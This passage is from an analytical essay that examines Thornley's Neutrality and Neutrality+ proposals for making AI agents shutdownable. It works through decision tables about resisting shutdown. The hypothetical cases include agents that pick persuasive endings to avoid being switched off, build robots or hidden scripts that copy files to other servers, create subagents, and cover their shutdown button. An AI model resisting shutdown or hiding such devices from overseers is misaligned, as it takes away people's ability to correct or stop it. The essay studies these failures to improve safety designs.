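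This balance is harder to achieve when shutdown is already likely. If the probability is 90%, the model can lower it by up to 90 percentage points but raise it by at most 10. Random interference will therefore tend to lower a high probability of shutdown. Unfortunately, the probability is likely to be high when people have found a reason to switch the model off.

The averages also assume that the model makes each choice afresh. A third reader of the essay argued that Thornley's training method, which gives an agent less reward for repeating the same length, would not produce such an agent. The agent could earn just as much reward by picking a length at random at the start of each run and then planning carefully for that length, even if that meant getting rid of someone who would interfere with the plan.

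Thornley accepted the point. He replied that developers could detect the pattern by looking at the final layer of the network, which would strongly favour one option at every choice after the first. He also suggested training the agent directly to give both options equal weight. If that failed, and the agent decided at the start of each run whether to take all 20 chances or none, the people with a 90% chance of shutting it down would keep that chance in half of the runs and have about an 11% chance in the other half.

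### Whether free shifts are rare

Thornley thinks that resisting shutdown almost always requires the agent to give something up, and if so, exactly free shifts will be rare. This is partly convincing, because to manipulate a user on purpose, a model has to work out how the user would react to each ending, which takes computing power it could have used for its task. A neutral agent won't give up even that much to improve its odds of avoiding shutdown, and this would prevent a good deal of deliberate manipulation. It helps less when the model has to predict people's reactions anyway, as when tutoring a student or drafting a speech, because it will already have predicted which ending would make the user more reluctant to shut it down.

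Exact ties may well be uncommon even so, but that doesn't mean Neutrality rules out the shifts that are nearly free. It rules out resisting shutdown when resisting takes resources away from the agent's goal. The two endings of the sentence take the same time and computing power, so any small difference in their value must come from how well each one serves the task. There is no general reason to expect the better ending to be the one that leaves the user willing to press the button. If the other ending is slightly better at every length, Neutrality requires the model to use it.

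Which ending is slightly better can also depend on the length. One might be better if the model is about to be shut down, and the other if it will run for another month. Suppose there are ten possible lengths, and at each one either ending is equally likely to be better, independently of the other lengths. The same ending would be better at all ten in only 2 of 1,024 cases. In the rest, the shift would be mixed, and Neutrality would leave the choice open, as it does with an exact tie. This example overstates the problem, because an ending that serves the task well today will probably serve it well next month. But it shows that ruling out exact ties does little by itself to bring a choice under the rule.

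Training may also be too coarse to detect small differences. Suppose it scores a model's speeches in whole numbers from 0 to 10, and two drafts both deserve a 7. The model could then choose either draft for any reason or none, even if one would make users slightly less inclined to switch the model off.

Thornley also replies that when neutral agents do resist shutdown on purpose, they will do it openly and with few resources. Hiding usually takes extra resources, which a neutral agent won't spend to change its chance of shutdown, so people can notice what it is doing and shut it down. This is plausible for an agent that copies itself to another server. But the persuasive sentence needs no hiding, because the user sees only one ending and has nothing to compare it with.

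Free chances to avoid shutdown could also add up even if they were rare. If one sentence in a thousand offered one, a model would have 20 in 20,000 sentences, which is about as much text as three novels. That is far too much for a single conversation, but a system that worked with the same team every day could write it within months.

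## Giving every trajectory length equal weight

The 2024 candidate rule makes the agent favour free shifts because its last step is to maximise expected utility, which rises when a more productive life becomes more likely. Without that step, the agent would have only Neutrality, which leaves too many choices undecided. Thornley shows this with a case he calls Exploit or Invest. Among lives of the same length, the agent prefers those that leave more money in its user's bank account. Exploit adds $1 at the first timestep and nothing at the second, while Invest adds nothing at the first and $3 at the second. With either option, there is a small chance that the agent is shut down before the investment would pay.

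| Option | Total if shutdown comes at timestep 2 (probability 0.01) | Total if shutdown comes at timestep 3 (probability 0.99) |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit | 1 | 1 |
| Invest | 0 | 3 |

Any sensible user would want the agent to invest, since Invest earns $2.97 on average and Exploit earns $1. But each option is better at one trajectory length, so Neutrality doesn't apply, and a neutral agent might choose Exploit every time. Leaving the agent free to do so doesn't make it safer, because neither option affects the odds of shutdown.

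Thornley's answer is Neutrality+. The agent adds up each option's utilities at every trajectory length and chooses the option with the larger sum, regardless of how likely each length is. Exploit has a sum of 1 + 1 = 2 and Invest has a sum of 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent invests.

### A sum without the odds

As before, let Xᵢ be what a lottery X gives the agent if its life has length i, and let uᵢ be the agent's utility function for lives of that length. Neutrality+ covers any two same-length lotteries X and Y with a finite number of possible lengths. The agent reliably chooses X over Y if

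Σ uᵢ(Xᵢ) > Σ uᵢ(Yᵢ),

where both sums run over all the possible lengths. An agent that maximises expected utility reliably chooses X over Y if

Σ p(i | X) uᵢ(Xᵢ) > Σ p(i | Y) uᵢ(Yᵢ),

where p(i | X) is the probability that its life has length i if it chooses X.

The probabilities in the second formula can differ between options, so an option can score higher just by making the more productive lengths more likely. This is how Resist beat Allow by 1.8 paperclips to 1.2 in the paperclip example. Without the probabilities, Allow scores 1 + 3 = 4 and Resist scores 0 + 2 = 2.

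The agent ignores only the probabilities of the trajectory lengths. It still takes other probabilities into account, because the utility at each length is an expected utility. Thornley gives the example of a robot that collects rubbish and can cross a busy road now or wait until it is clear. If it crosses now, it has an even chance of working for all four timesteps before shutdown, with a utility of 1 at each, and an even chance of being wrecked by a car and achieving nothing. If it waits, it loses the first timestep and works safely for the other three. The robot is certain that the shutdown signal will come at timestep 5 either way. A trajectory's length depends on when the signal arrives, even if the robot is wrecked earlier, so every possible trajectory has the same length. Crossing has an expected utility of 2 at that length and waiting has 3, so the robot waits.

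Thornley compares the agent to a person who is certain that she can't change her chance of dying at any moment. If she thought an early death unlikely, she would still make long-term investments, but she wouldn't bother trying to live longer. The agent behaves like this person but doesn't need to share her belief. Thornley counts this as an advantage over proposals to make an agent believe that shutdown is impossible. That belief might be hard to instil, and the agent might later discover that it was false, or keep it and revise its understanding of physics to fit.

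### One scale for lives of different lengths

Adding utilities from trajectories of different lengths makes sense only if they are on the same scale. For each length, Thornley assumes that the agent's preferences among lotteries of that length obey the four standard axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Such preferences can be represented by numbers whose differences can be compared, so that one improvement can be twice as large as another. But this gives each length its own scale and unit. We could know how much the agent values a second dollar in a short trajectory and still not know how that compares with a second dollar in a long one.

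The choice of units can reverse a decision. If utility were measured in dimes for the short life and dollars for the long one, Exploit's sum would be 10 + 1 = 11 and Invest's would still be 3, so the agent would exploit. "Equal weight" therefore has no definite meaning without an exchange rate between the lengths. The obvious way to find one would be to match short lives with long lives that the agent likes equally, but an agent that satisfies POST has no such preferences.

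Thornley gets around this with a condition he calls the Ramsey Yardstick, after the philosopher Frank Ramsey. As Elliott explains in *Ramsey without Ethical Neutrality*, Ramsey's essay "Truth and Probability" sketches a way to measure people's degrees of belief empirically. Ramsey's method also measures how much people value things by which gambles they will trade for others. Thornley borrows this part of the method, but uses the length of the agent's life in place of a coin toss.

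| Lottery | If the life has length 1 (probability 0.5) | If the life has length 2 (probability 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Early | ⟨1, shutdown⟩ | ⟨0, 0, shutdown⟩ |
| Late | ⟨0, shutdown⟩ | ⟨0, 1, shutdown⟩ |

Early pays a dollar only if the life is short, and Late pays a dollar only if it is long. If the agent is indifferent between them, an extra dollar must be worth as much to it in the short life as in the long one. In general, for any lengths l and m,

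uₗ(Xₗ) − uₗ(Yₗ) = uₘ(Xₘ) − uₘ(Yₘ)

if and only if the agent is indifferent between ½Xₗ + ½Yₘ and ½Yₗ + ½Xₘ. Early and Late have the same odds, so this comparison doesn't depend on any attitude the agent might have to changes in the odds.

Developers can set the exchange rate by first training the agent to choose at random between Early and Late. Random choice alone would be consistent with either indifference or a preferential gap, so they also train the agent to respond to improvements. If Early pays $2 instead of $1, for example, the agent should always take it over Late. One pair of lotteries is enough to fix the exchange rate between two lengths, because Thornley proves that every other pair would give the same rate if the agent meets two further conditions, which he also uses to derive Neutrality+. This makes the training more practical, but an agent that might run for a million timesteps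 would still have to generalise from the few lengths it was trained on.

### Fixed odds in place of real ones

An agent need not give a dollar in a short trajectory as much weight as a dollar in a long one, and in Exploit or Invest it probably shouldn't. Suppose the investment returned $1.50 instead of $3. Invest would still earn more on average than Exploit, $1.485 against $1. But adding the returns at the two lengths gives $1.50 for Invest and $2 for Exploit, so the agent would exploit. It acts as if the probability of shutdown were 50% instead of 1%, and would turn down any investment that returned less than $2.

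How bad this is depends on the number of possible lengths and on when the investment pays. With ten possible lengths, a return of $1.50 at the second timestep would arrive in time at nine of them, so Invest would total 13.5 and Exploit 10. But if the money arrived only at the tenth timestep, even a return of $9 would be too small.

Thornley proposes changing the exchange rate. To make the agent act as if one length were half as likely as another, developers train it to value an extra $1 at the first length as much as an extra 50 cents at the second. In Exploit or Invest, they could make $1 in the short life worth about one cent in the long one. This amounts to weighting dollars in the short life by 0.01 and dollars in the long life by 0.99. With a return of $1.50, Exploit then scores 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 1 = 1 and Invest scores 0.99 × 1.5 = 1.485, so the agent invests. Developers can imitate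 any fixed distribution of lengths this way. If there are infinitely many possible lengths, the weights must shrink fast enough to keep the sum finite.

The weights are equal only in units of utility, and developers can make them as unequal as they like in dollars or anything else the user cares about. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* accordingly describes Neutrality+ as expected utility maximisation with a fixed distribution of lengths that need not be uniform. What matters for shutdown is that the agent uses the same distribution for every option.

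The speechwriting case shows how much the weights can matter. Each option's scores at the earlier and later shutdowns are in brackets. The first three columns of figures apply fixed weights to these scores. The last column weights them by the option's actual probabilities of earlier and later shutdown, which are 60% and 40% for the default and 30% and 70% for the shifts.

| Option | Equal weights | Weights of 0.6 and 0.4 | Weights of 0.3 and 0.7 | Expected score |
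|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default (4, 9) | 13 | 6.0 | 7.5 | 6.0 |
| Costly shift (3, 8) | 11 | 5.0 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Free shift (4, 9) | 13 | 6.0 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Mixed shift (3, 10) | 13 | 5.8 | 7.9 | 7.9 |

With any fixed weights, the costly shift ranks below the default and the free shift ranks equal to it. The mixed shift can rank equal to, below or above the default, so whether the model makes that shift depends on the weights the developers choose. A model that maximised its expected score would prefer all three shifts to the default.

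A disadvantage of fixed weights is that they don't change when the agent learns something new. Suppose the user of the money-making agent decides to replace it, so that shutdown will come at timestep 2 with a probability of 0.99 whatever the agent does. Exploit would still earn $1, while an investment returning $3 would now earn 3 cents on average. With its old weights of 0.01 and 0.99, the agent would invest even if it knew exactly how likely an early shutdown was.

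Thornley criticises earlier proposals by Stuart Armstrong and Koen Holtman on similar grounds. The agents in those proposals behave as if they were certain not to be shut down, so they make long-term investments even when they will almost certainly shut down before the money comes in. An agent that follows Neutrality+ can at least give early shutdown some weight, but it has a milder form of the same problem whenever the real odds differ from its weights. Thorstad calls the performance lost by agents that won't extend their lives a safety tax, meaning usefulness given up for safety. Fixed weights add to that tax because they can lead the agent to plan badly even when it has no influence over shutdown.

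### How the odds drop out

Thornley derives Neutrality+ from Neutrality and a few other conditions. He does this by finding lotteries in between the two that the agent is comparing and rebalancing their utilities. Suppose X gives a utility of 3 at each of two lengths, while Y gives 4 at the shorter length and 1 at the longer one. Neutrality can't settle the choice directly, because Y is better at the shorter length, but two other lotteries, A and B, can connect X and Y.

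| Lottery | Utility at the shorter length | Utility at the longer length | Sum | Odds of the two lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3 | 3 | 6 | Any |
| A | 3 | 2.5 | 5.5 | Even |
| B | 4.2 | 1.3 | 5.5 | Even |
| Y | 4 | 1 | 5 | Any |

1. The agent prefers X to A by Neutrality, because X is as good at the shorter length and better at the longer one.
2. The agent is indifferent between A and B by the Ramsey Yardstick. B gives 1.2 more at the shorter length and 1.2 less at the longer one, and both lotteries have even odds.
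3. The agent prefers B to Y by Neutrality, because B is better at both lengths.
4. By Transitivity, which lets the agent's preferences and indifferences be chained together, the agent prefers X to Y.

The proof would be the same even if X made the shorter life almost certain and Y made it very unlikely. The odds change between X and A and again between B and Y, and Neutrality applies at both steps whatever the odds are. Neutrality+ is therefore no more secure than Neutrality, which depends on the costly-shifts principle.

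With three or more lengths, the proof needs another premise. Suppose X and Y also give a utility of 2 at a third length. A and B would then have to include that length too, and give each length a probability of one third. The Yardstick covers only lotteries over two lengths, so it doesn't by itself imply that the agent is still indifferent between A and B.

Thornley fills this gap with a condition called Indifference Between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries. It applies when two lotteries both assign the same probability to any given trajectory length. The agent is indifferent between them if and only if it is also indifferent between the lotteries formed by mixing each, in the same proportion, with some third lottery. In the example, the third lottery is the life of the third length.

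As Thornley words it, the condition allows any third lottery, and so it contradicts Neutrality+. Suppose the agent that is indifferent between Early and Late is offered two mixtures. One gives Early a weight of 0.2, the other gives Late a weight of 0.2, and both give a guaranteed ⟨1, shutdown⟩ the remaining 0.8. The condition implies that the agent is indifferent between the two mixtures.

But the sums differ. In the mixture with Early, every short life earns $1 and every long life earns nothing, so the sum is 1. In the mixture with Late, every long life earns $1. The agent has a short life that earns $1 with probability 0.8 and a short life that earns nothing with probability 0.1, so the average for short lives is 0.8 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.89. The sum is about 1.89, and Neutrality+ requires the agent to choose this mixture. Adding short lives that earn $1 to Late raises its average for short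 lives and leaves its average for long lives at $1.

This looks like a slip in the wording. The proof still works if we restrict the third lottery to one that either shares no lengths with the other two or gives each length the same probability as they do. Thornley's proofs use only these two kinds. The two-length version of the proof doesn't need the condition, so the problem doesn't affect a choice like the one between Allow and Free Resist.

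### What happens when the sums are equal

In the paperclip example with a free way to resist, the options Allow and Free Resist both have a sum of 4. Their sums would stay equal under any other weights, because the two options have the same utility at each length.

Neutrality+ requires a choice only when one sum is larger than the other, so as stated it doesn't settle this case. The proof can't be extended to ties either. In the earlier example, X had a sum of 6 and Y had a sum of 5, and that difference allowed a small loss between X and A and another between B and Y. When the sums are equal, there is no difference to divide into losses, and Neutrality doesn't apply to those steps without them.

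An agent could even follow Neutrality+ exactly and still take every free shift. Imagine one that compares sums first and, whenever they are equal, picks the option with the higher expected utility. Like an agent that follows the 2024 candidate, it would refuse to give up even a thousandth of a paperclip to resist shutdown, but it would always choose Free Resist over Allow. This agent meets every premise of the proof, once the third lottery is restricted, so those premises can't show that an agent is indifferent between the two. (Developers could use the same freedom to have ties broken in favour of the default.)

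To rule out such an agent, Thornley needs the generalised form of Better Chances, under which changing only the odds never makes a lottery better or worse. The only way to improve Allow is then to raise its utility at some trajectory length. That would bring its sum above 4, and the agent would choose it over Free Resist. The agent is therefore indifferent between the two options, rather than having a preferential gap between them.

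Thornley says that although POST makes the agent's preferences incomplete, Neutrality+ makes them complete among same-length lotteries, which are the only options a competent agent faces once people put it to work. The gaps between trajectories of different lengths are still the reason the agent ignores the odds. But Neutrality+ doesn't quite make these preferences complete, because it leaves the ties open. Adding the same condition as before, that changes in the odds never matter by themselves, makes the agent indifferent in every tie, including ties like (3, 2) against (4, 1), where the Yardstick connects the two.

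Generalised Better Chances is a natural condition for an agent that doesn't care how long it lives, and it would make the agent behave better in this case than a maximiser. Under expected utility, Free Resist has an advantage of 1.6 paperclips, so a maximiser always chooses it. Equal weighting removes that advantage, so the agent no longer has a steady reason to make free changes that keep it running. But the agent is then indifferent, and it has no reason to leave its chance of shutdown alone either.

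## When the stronger rule favours the shift: evidence of power and a robot built in advance

Neutrality+ gives the agent no reason to prefer Free Resist to Allow as long as resisting changes only the odds of shutdown, because both options then have the same utility at each length. But an agent that resists and survives may learn something from its survival, such as that it is stronger than it thought, and may then expect to achieve more. The utility at each length includes whatever the agent would learn by living that long, so changing the odds can also change the utilities.

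Thornley discusses two cases in which an agent that follows Neutrality+ may give something up and end up less likely to shut down early.

### Evidence of power

Thornley credits the idea for this case to Christian Tarsney and Ryan Greenblatt. It is the paperclip example with one number changed.

| Option | Total if shutdown comes at timestep 2 | Total if shutdown comes at timestep 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
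| Allow | 1 (probability 0.9) | 3 (probability 0.1) | 4 |
| Resist* | 0 (probability 0.1) | 10 (probability 0.9) | 10 |

By resisting, the agent still gives up the paperclip it would have made at the first timestep. But if it resists and is still running at the second timestep, it takes this as evidence of its own power and expects to make 10 paperclips then instead of 2.

This is a mixed shift, worse at the shorter length and better at the longer one, so Neutrality doesn't settle whether to resist. Neutrality+ favours resisting by 10 to 4, whatever the odds.

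To reverse the result by changing the weights, developers would have to give the short life more than seven times the weight of the long one. An agent with those weights would be a poor investor, because in a choice like Exploit or Invest, it would pass up any investment that returned less than eight times what it could have earned straight away.

### Why survival counts as evidence

Thornley stipulates the figure of 10. A smaller example shows where such a figure could come from. Suppose the agent has a one in ten chance of being strong and able to make 11 paperclips at the second timestep. Otherwise it is weak and can make 1, so the average is 2, as in the original example. If the agent allows shutdown, it has a 10% chance of still running at the second timestep, whether it is strong or weak. If it resists, it loses its first paperclip, and its chance of still running is 90% if it is strong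 and 10% if it is weak.

Of 100 agents in this position, ten are strong and ninety are weak. If all of them resist, nine of each kind survive. Half the survivors are strong, so an agent that resists and survives should expect to make 6 paperclips. Resisting therefore gives 0 at the shorter length and 6 at the longer one, while allowing shutdown gives 1 and 3. The sums are 6 for resisting and 4 for allowing shutdown, so the agent resists.

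If the agent knew whether it was strong or weak, it would allow shutdown. A strong agent would compare 1 and 12 for allowing with 0 and 11 for resisting, and a weak one would compare 1 and 2 with 0 and 1. Resisting is a costly shift in both cases, so Neutrality forbids it. The agent resists only because it doesn't know which kind it is. This is a form of Simpson's paradox, in which a comparison that holds in every group reverses when the groups are combined.

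An ordinary maximiser would allow shutdown here. Its expected total is 1.2 paperclips if it allows shutdown and 0.18 × 6 = 1.08 if it resists, since it has only an 18% chance of surviving to make the 6. The agent that follows Neutrality+ ignores that 18%, so it counts the 6 in full and resists, even though the rule is meant to keep agents from resisting shutdown.

Thornley points out that the problem arises even under causal decision theory, which tells an agent to weigh only what its choice would bring about, and not to treat the choice as a sign of how strong it is. The problem requires only that the agent suppose its life has a certain length. In the smaller example, surviving after resisting is evidence that the agent is strong, even though the decision to resist is not.

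The smaller example is also more believable than Thornley's. In his, resisting works nine times in ten, and an agent can't learn much from a success it was almost sure of. If it first expected to make 2 paperclips, surviving could raise its estimate to at most 2 ÷ 0.9, or about 2.2. To reach 10, it would have to treat its own decision to resist as further evidence of power, or start out expecting far more than 2 and treat permission to keep running as evidence of weakness. Both are possible, but survival alone will not usually produce a large gain in utility together with a large change in the odds.

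### Would such agents resist feebly?

Thornley doesn't expect these situations to cause much trouble in practice, partly because an agent that allows shutdown and keeps running gets evidence that people are willing to let it pursue its goals. He expects this to outweigh the evidence of power, because agents will probably be less sure about people than about themselves. With equal weights, the evidence about people would have to raise the agent's expected output at the second timestep from 2 paperclips to more than 8 in his example, and to more than 4 in the smaller one. That may happen with an agent whose developers have measured its abilities thoroughly, but it seems less likely for one that has just received new tools and doesn't know what it can do with them.

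Another of his replies is that surviving after a feeble attempt would be even stronger evidence of power than surviving after a serious one. He adds a third option in which the agent resists with few resources. The agent then makes no paperclips at the first timestep and 11 at the second, which it reaches with probability 0.1001, compared with 0.1 under Allow. By Neutrality, the agent prefers this to resisting with many resources, which also yields 0 at the first timestep but only 10 at the second. Neutrality+ still favours resisting, now by 11 to 4, but the attempt raises the agent's probability of survival by only 0.0001.

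It would be very reassuring if agents did behave like this. But nearly all the agents that survive with a probability of 0.1001 might have survived anyway, because people would have left them alone. Suppose, in the smaller example, that a feeble attempt raises a strong agent's chance of survival from 10% to 10.1% and does nothing for a weak one, which gives the same overall probability of 0.1001. The survivors are then almost the same mixture as the agents that survive by allowing shutdown, so a survivor should expect about 2.01 paperclips. Even if the feeble attempt were free, its sum would be about 4.01, compared with 6 for a serious attempt, so the agent would make the serious attempt.

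Thornley's reply works better if even a feeble attempt makes people determined to shut the agent down, so that only strong agents avoid shutdown. Whether a feeble attempt is good evidence depends on how people respond to it, as well as on how little the agent put into it.

His argument is stronger when he says that these effects fade as the agent learns more about its own power and about people, while the loss from resisting does not. In the smaller example, a single reliable test of strength would lead the agent to allow shutdown, whatever the result. Developers who test an agent's abilities and give it the results would remove one of its reasons to resist.

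Training agents to dislike resisting helps less here than when the shift is free, because the dislike has to outweigh a gain. In Evidence of Power, the dislike would have to outweigh three paperclips at each length to bring the sum for Resist* below 4.

### A robot and a coin toss

The other case is a version of what Soares and others (2015) called managing the news, where an agent arranges in advance to resist shutdown after good news, or to bring about its own shutdown after bad news. Thornley adapts their example to the agent that earns money for its user.

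The agent earns $1 at each of the first two timesteps, and a coin toss decides what happens after that. If the coin lands tails, the agent earns nothing at the third timestep and shuts down at the fourth. If it lands heads, the agent has an 80% chance of shutting down at the third timestep. If it doesn't shut down then, it earns $3 and shuts down at the fourth. Before the toss, the agent can build a robot that will resist shutdown on its behalf if the coin lands heads, cutting the chance of shutdown at the third timestep from 80% to 20%. The table shows the average outcomes over 100 runs.

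| Result | Total earned | Runs without the robot | Runs with the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tails, shutdown at timestep 4 | $2 | 50 | 50 |
| Heads, shutdown at timestep 3 | $2 | 40 | 10 |
| Heads, shutdown at timestep 4 | $5 | 10 | 40 |

If shutdown comes at timestep 3, the agent has earned $2 with or without the robot. If it comes at timestep 4, the agent has earned an average of (50 × 2 + 10 × 5) ÷ 60 = $2.50 without the robot and (50 × 2 + 40 × 5) ÷ 90, or about $3.33, with it.

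Building the robot raises the share of long lives that follow heads from one in six to four in nine, although it doesn't make heads more likely or raise what the agent earns from any given combination of coin result and length of life. So when the agent supposes that it will live to timestep 4, it should be more confident that it was lucky with the coin if it has built the robot.

This happens only because the robot is selective. Suppose tails carried the same 80% risk of early shutdown and the robot cut that to 20% as well. Then half the long lives would follow heads, and long lives would average $3.50, whether or not the agent built the robot. Building it would be a free shift, and the agent wouldn't pay anything for it.

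If the agent gives up nothing to build the selective robot, building it is a profitable shift, as good as the default at the shorter length and better at the longer one. So even Neutrality, the weaker rule, requires the agent to build it, which lowers the probability of shutdown at timestep 3 from 40% to 10%. Developers therefore can't prevent this shift by replacing Neutrality+ with Neutrality.

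### What the agent will pay

Suppose the robot costs c dollars, which the agent pays at the first timestep. The user is c dollars poorer at both lengths, so the utilities are 2 − c and 3.33 − c. Without the robot they are 2 and 2.50, which sum to 4.50.

| Price of the robot | Utility at the shorter length | Utility at the longer length | Sum | Neutrality | Neutrality+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 2.00 | 3.33 | 5.33 | Requires it | Builds |
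| $0.25 | 1.75 | 3.08 | 4.83 | Leaves it open | Builds |
| $0.50 | 1.50 | 2.83 | 4.33 | Leaves it open | Doesn't build |
| $1.00 | 1.00 | 2.33 | 3.33 | Forbids it | Doesn't build |

Under Neutrality+, the agent builds the robot if the gain at the longer length is greater than the combined cost at both lengths. The gain is 10/3 − 5/2 = 5/6 of a dollar, so the agent builds if 2c < 5/6, which means at any price below 5/12 of a dollar, or about 42 cents.

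In Thornley's example of a costly robot, the price is $1, and he correctly concludes that Neutrality+ makes the agent leave it unbuilt. But at $1 the robot is worse at both lengths, so plain Neutrality already rules it out, and only lower prices test the stronger rule. He does say that the cost has to be large enough for Neutrality+ to count against building, which here means more than about 18% of the $2.30 that the agent would otherwise expect to earn.

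The limit of 42 cents also depends on the weights. If the shorter length has weight w and the longer one 1 − w, the agent will pay up to (1 − w) × 5/6 of a dollar. Weights of 0.01 and 0.99, like those that made the agent a sensible investor, raise the limit to about 83 cents. A maximiser would pay up to 90 cents, because building raises its expected earnings from $2.30 to $3.20. So weights that favour long lives, which developers may want in order to make the agent useful, make it willing to pay almost as much for this robot as a maximiser would.

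### What "never pays" means

Under Neutrality+, the agent buys a 25-cent robot that makes early shutdown less likely. The robot lowers the chance of shutdown at timestep 3 by 30 percentage points. However the coin lands and whenever shutdown comes, it leaves the user 25 cents poorer than they would be in the same circumstances without it. Someone who had read only Thornley's short version of Neutrality, that the agent never pays costs to shift probability between lengths, would expect the agent to refuse the robot.

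There is no contradiction, because a shift that spends money isn't costly if it raises utility at some length, counting anything the agent would learn from living that long. A more accurate summary of Neutrality is that the agent accepts a loss at one length only if it gains at another. Neutrality+ also requires the gains to at least equal the losses, on scales chosen by the agent's developers.

An agent can satisfy both of these conditions without attaching any value to staying on. The robot is attractive because it makes a long life better evidence of a good coin toss. Unlike an agent that wants to survive, this agent would see no value in a device that extended its life without improving that evidence. But the robot would be just as hard to get past if people wanted to shut the agent down after heads.

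The agent is also no longer willing to pay once it knows how the coin landed. Suppose it couldn't build the robot in advance, the coin has landed heads, and it can now spend $1 on resisting. Thornley gives the utilities from that point on as 1 and 4 if the agent doesn't interfere and 0 and 3 if it resists. Resisting is a costly shift, so the agent allows shutdown. If the coin lands tails, there is no early shutdown to resist. So the agent will pay before the toss even though it would refuse to pay after either result.

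This pattern violates Independence, the axiom that an agent that prefers one lottery to another should still prefer it when both are mixed in the same proportion with a third. Agents that violate it can fall into money pumps, sequences of trades that are certain to leave them poorer. Thornley considers the worry that an agent might change its own preferences to protect itself and end up with preferences that favour resisting shutdown. He thinks such changes will be difficult and take many resources, and that agents will make them in the way that takes the fewest, which people are likely to notice.

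### Whether anyone needs to worry about the robot

To manage the news, the agent must bind itself, or something it controls, to do what it won't want to do when the time comes. Thornley argues that this will take resources, just as resisting shutdown does. That is less reassuring here than it was for ordinary resistance, because a small cost only changes building the robot from a profitable shift into a mixed one. Neutrality then no longer requires building it, but Neutrality+ still favours it until the cost reaches 42 cents. For a software agent, the "robot" might be a short script that copies files to another server if sales pass a certain figure. Writing it could cost a tiny fraction of what the agent earns.

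An agent might also build things other than the robot. In a comment, Thornley concedes that POST alone doesn't guarantee that an agent won't create subagents, meaning further agents that work on its behalf. It would create them if doing so looked good enough at each length. He adds that an agent can easily copy itself and its copies will be neutral too, whereas making a capable agent that isn't neutral would probably require a training process with its own alignment problems. This is a good point about subagents as capable as their maker, but it has little bearing on a script with one instruction.

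Thornley's most persuasive reply is that agents will manage the news openly. He compares a hidden robot that costs $1 with an open one that costs 50 cents. The probability of immediate shutdown is 0.99 with the open robot, because it is so conspicuous, and 0.01 with the hidden one. Immediate shutdown earns nothing in either case. At the two longer lengths, the open robot earns $1.50 and $2.83, and the hidden one earns $1.00 and $2.33. Since the agent ignores the probabilities, Neutrality requires it to prefer the open robot, even though people will then almost certainly stop it. A maximiser would pay the extra 50 cents for the hidden robot to avoid being stopped.

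The reply depends on the assumptions that hiding costs more and that people respond by shutting the agent down. Hiding the script could cost no more than leaving it in plain view, particularly among thousands of lines of code that the agent had to write anyway. And if people only dismantled the robot and let the agent carry on, an open robot would bring no gain at the longer length, so the agent would have a reason to pay for a hidden one. At a price of 25 cents, for example, a hidden robot that worked would still have a sum of 4.83, while an open one that people always dismantled would be worse than building nothing. Overseers who find such a device should therefore shut the agent down, not just remove the device.

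Thornley's last reply concerns cases where the cheapest commitment is hidden. He expects agents to commit themselves mostly to shutting down, because removing long runs with low utility raises the average just as adding good ones does. The coin-toss example supports this. Suppose that instead of the robot, the agent builds a switch that shuts it down at timestep 3 in 49 of the 50 runs where the coin lands tails. Of the runs that reach timestep 4, ten follow heads and one follows tails, so they average about $4.73. The utility at the shorter length is still $2. Adding the two gives 6.73 for the switch, compared with 5.33 for a free robot.

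Once the agent has the switch, the robot adds little. The long lives average about $4.93 with both, and the agent would pay only about 10 cents for the robot instead of 42. If the switch never failed, every long life would follow heads and the robot would add nothing.

Thornley calls commitments of this kind fairly benign, and they are better than robots that fight for the agent's survival. But they would still be a nuisance for users, because an agent that shut itself down after every result short of the best would abandon a lot of ordinary work. If it had no direct way to shut itself down, it might also misbehave to get people to do it.

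Any remaining resistance would come only after the best possible news, so Thornley concludes that resistance would be no more likely than that news. This limits how often agents would resist, but not how much harm they could do when they did. For an agent that wants only paperclips, the best possible news might be that it has found a way to turn a whole city's steel into them, which is when people would most need to shut it down.

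## Changes in shutdown odds that come with a gain: the factory and the theft

The selective robot was attractive only because it changed what a long life would indicate about a coin toss. Ordinary work can change the odds of shutdown more directly. Much of what a capable agent does affects how easily people can switch it off, or how much they want to. When the work that best serves the agent's goal also changes those odds, the change comes with a gain, and Neutrality requires the agent to make it.

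### The factory on the button

In a case that Thornley calls Paperclip Factory, developers have made an agent neutral, but it cares only about paperclips. It builds a factory in the most convenient place, which happens to be on top of the only button that shuts it down. (In an earlier version, a money-making agent puts a lemonade stand there.) The agent already spends everything it has on making paperclips, so it couldn't make more by leaving the button clear. The argument that resisting shutdown almost always uses resources the agent could have put toward its goal therefore doesn't cover this case.

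Suppose the agent can build a factory either in a meadow or over its shutdown button, where the ground is slightly better. If it builds over the button, people have only a small chance of shutting it down early.

| Site | Paperclips if shutdown comes at timestep 2 | Paperclips if shutdown comes at timestep 3 | Probability of shutdown at timestep 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meadow | 100 | 200 | 0.9 |
| Over the button | 101 | 201 | 0.01 |

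The site over the button is one paperclip better at each length, so the agent builds there. An advantage of a thousandth of a paperclip at just one length would be enough. The last column doesn't affect the agent's decision. If the sites were equally good, building over the button would be a free shift, and an agent that breaks ties at random would cover its button half the time.

Thornley replies that the agent resists shutdown only by accident, and would leave the button alone if the button were somewhere else. The example supports this. If the agent could make one more paperclip at each length in the meadow than over the button, it would build in the meadow and accept a 90% chance of early shutdown. A maximiser would build over the button even if it lost 80 paperclips at each length by doing so, because its expected total would still be 119, against 110 for the meadow. So people could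 get a neutral agent to move its factory by charging a small rent for the ground over the button, if they foresaw the problem.

Thornley's main remedy requires less foresight. He recommends having several ways to shut the agent down, so that the agent is extremely unlikely to block them all by chance. If a building project had an independent one in fifty chance of blocking each of four mechanisms, only one project in 6.25 million would block all four. An agent that wanted to avoid shutdown would look for all four, but a neutral agent won't spend anything on the search.

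But the chances are not always independent. Suppose a company asks an agent to keep its computer systems, including the one the agent runs on, working through power cuts, hardware failures and attacks. The agent installs spare generators, copies everything to servers in other countries, and sets each copy to restart any other that stops. This does what the company asked, but a system that survives the loss of any one part will also survive many attempts to switch it off. The agent has blocked several shutdown mechanisms for the same reason, and it will block more of them as it gets better at the job.

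A critic of the proposal made a similar point in a forum exchange with Thornley. The critic imagined a paperclip maker whose factories could withstand bombs because the best factory designs are naturally robust, not because it expected an attack.

### When people no longer want to press the button

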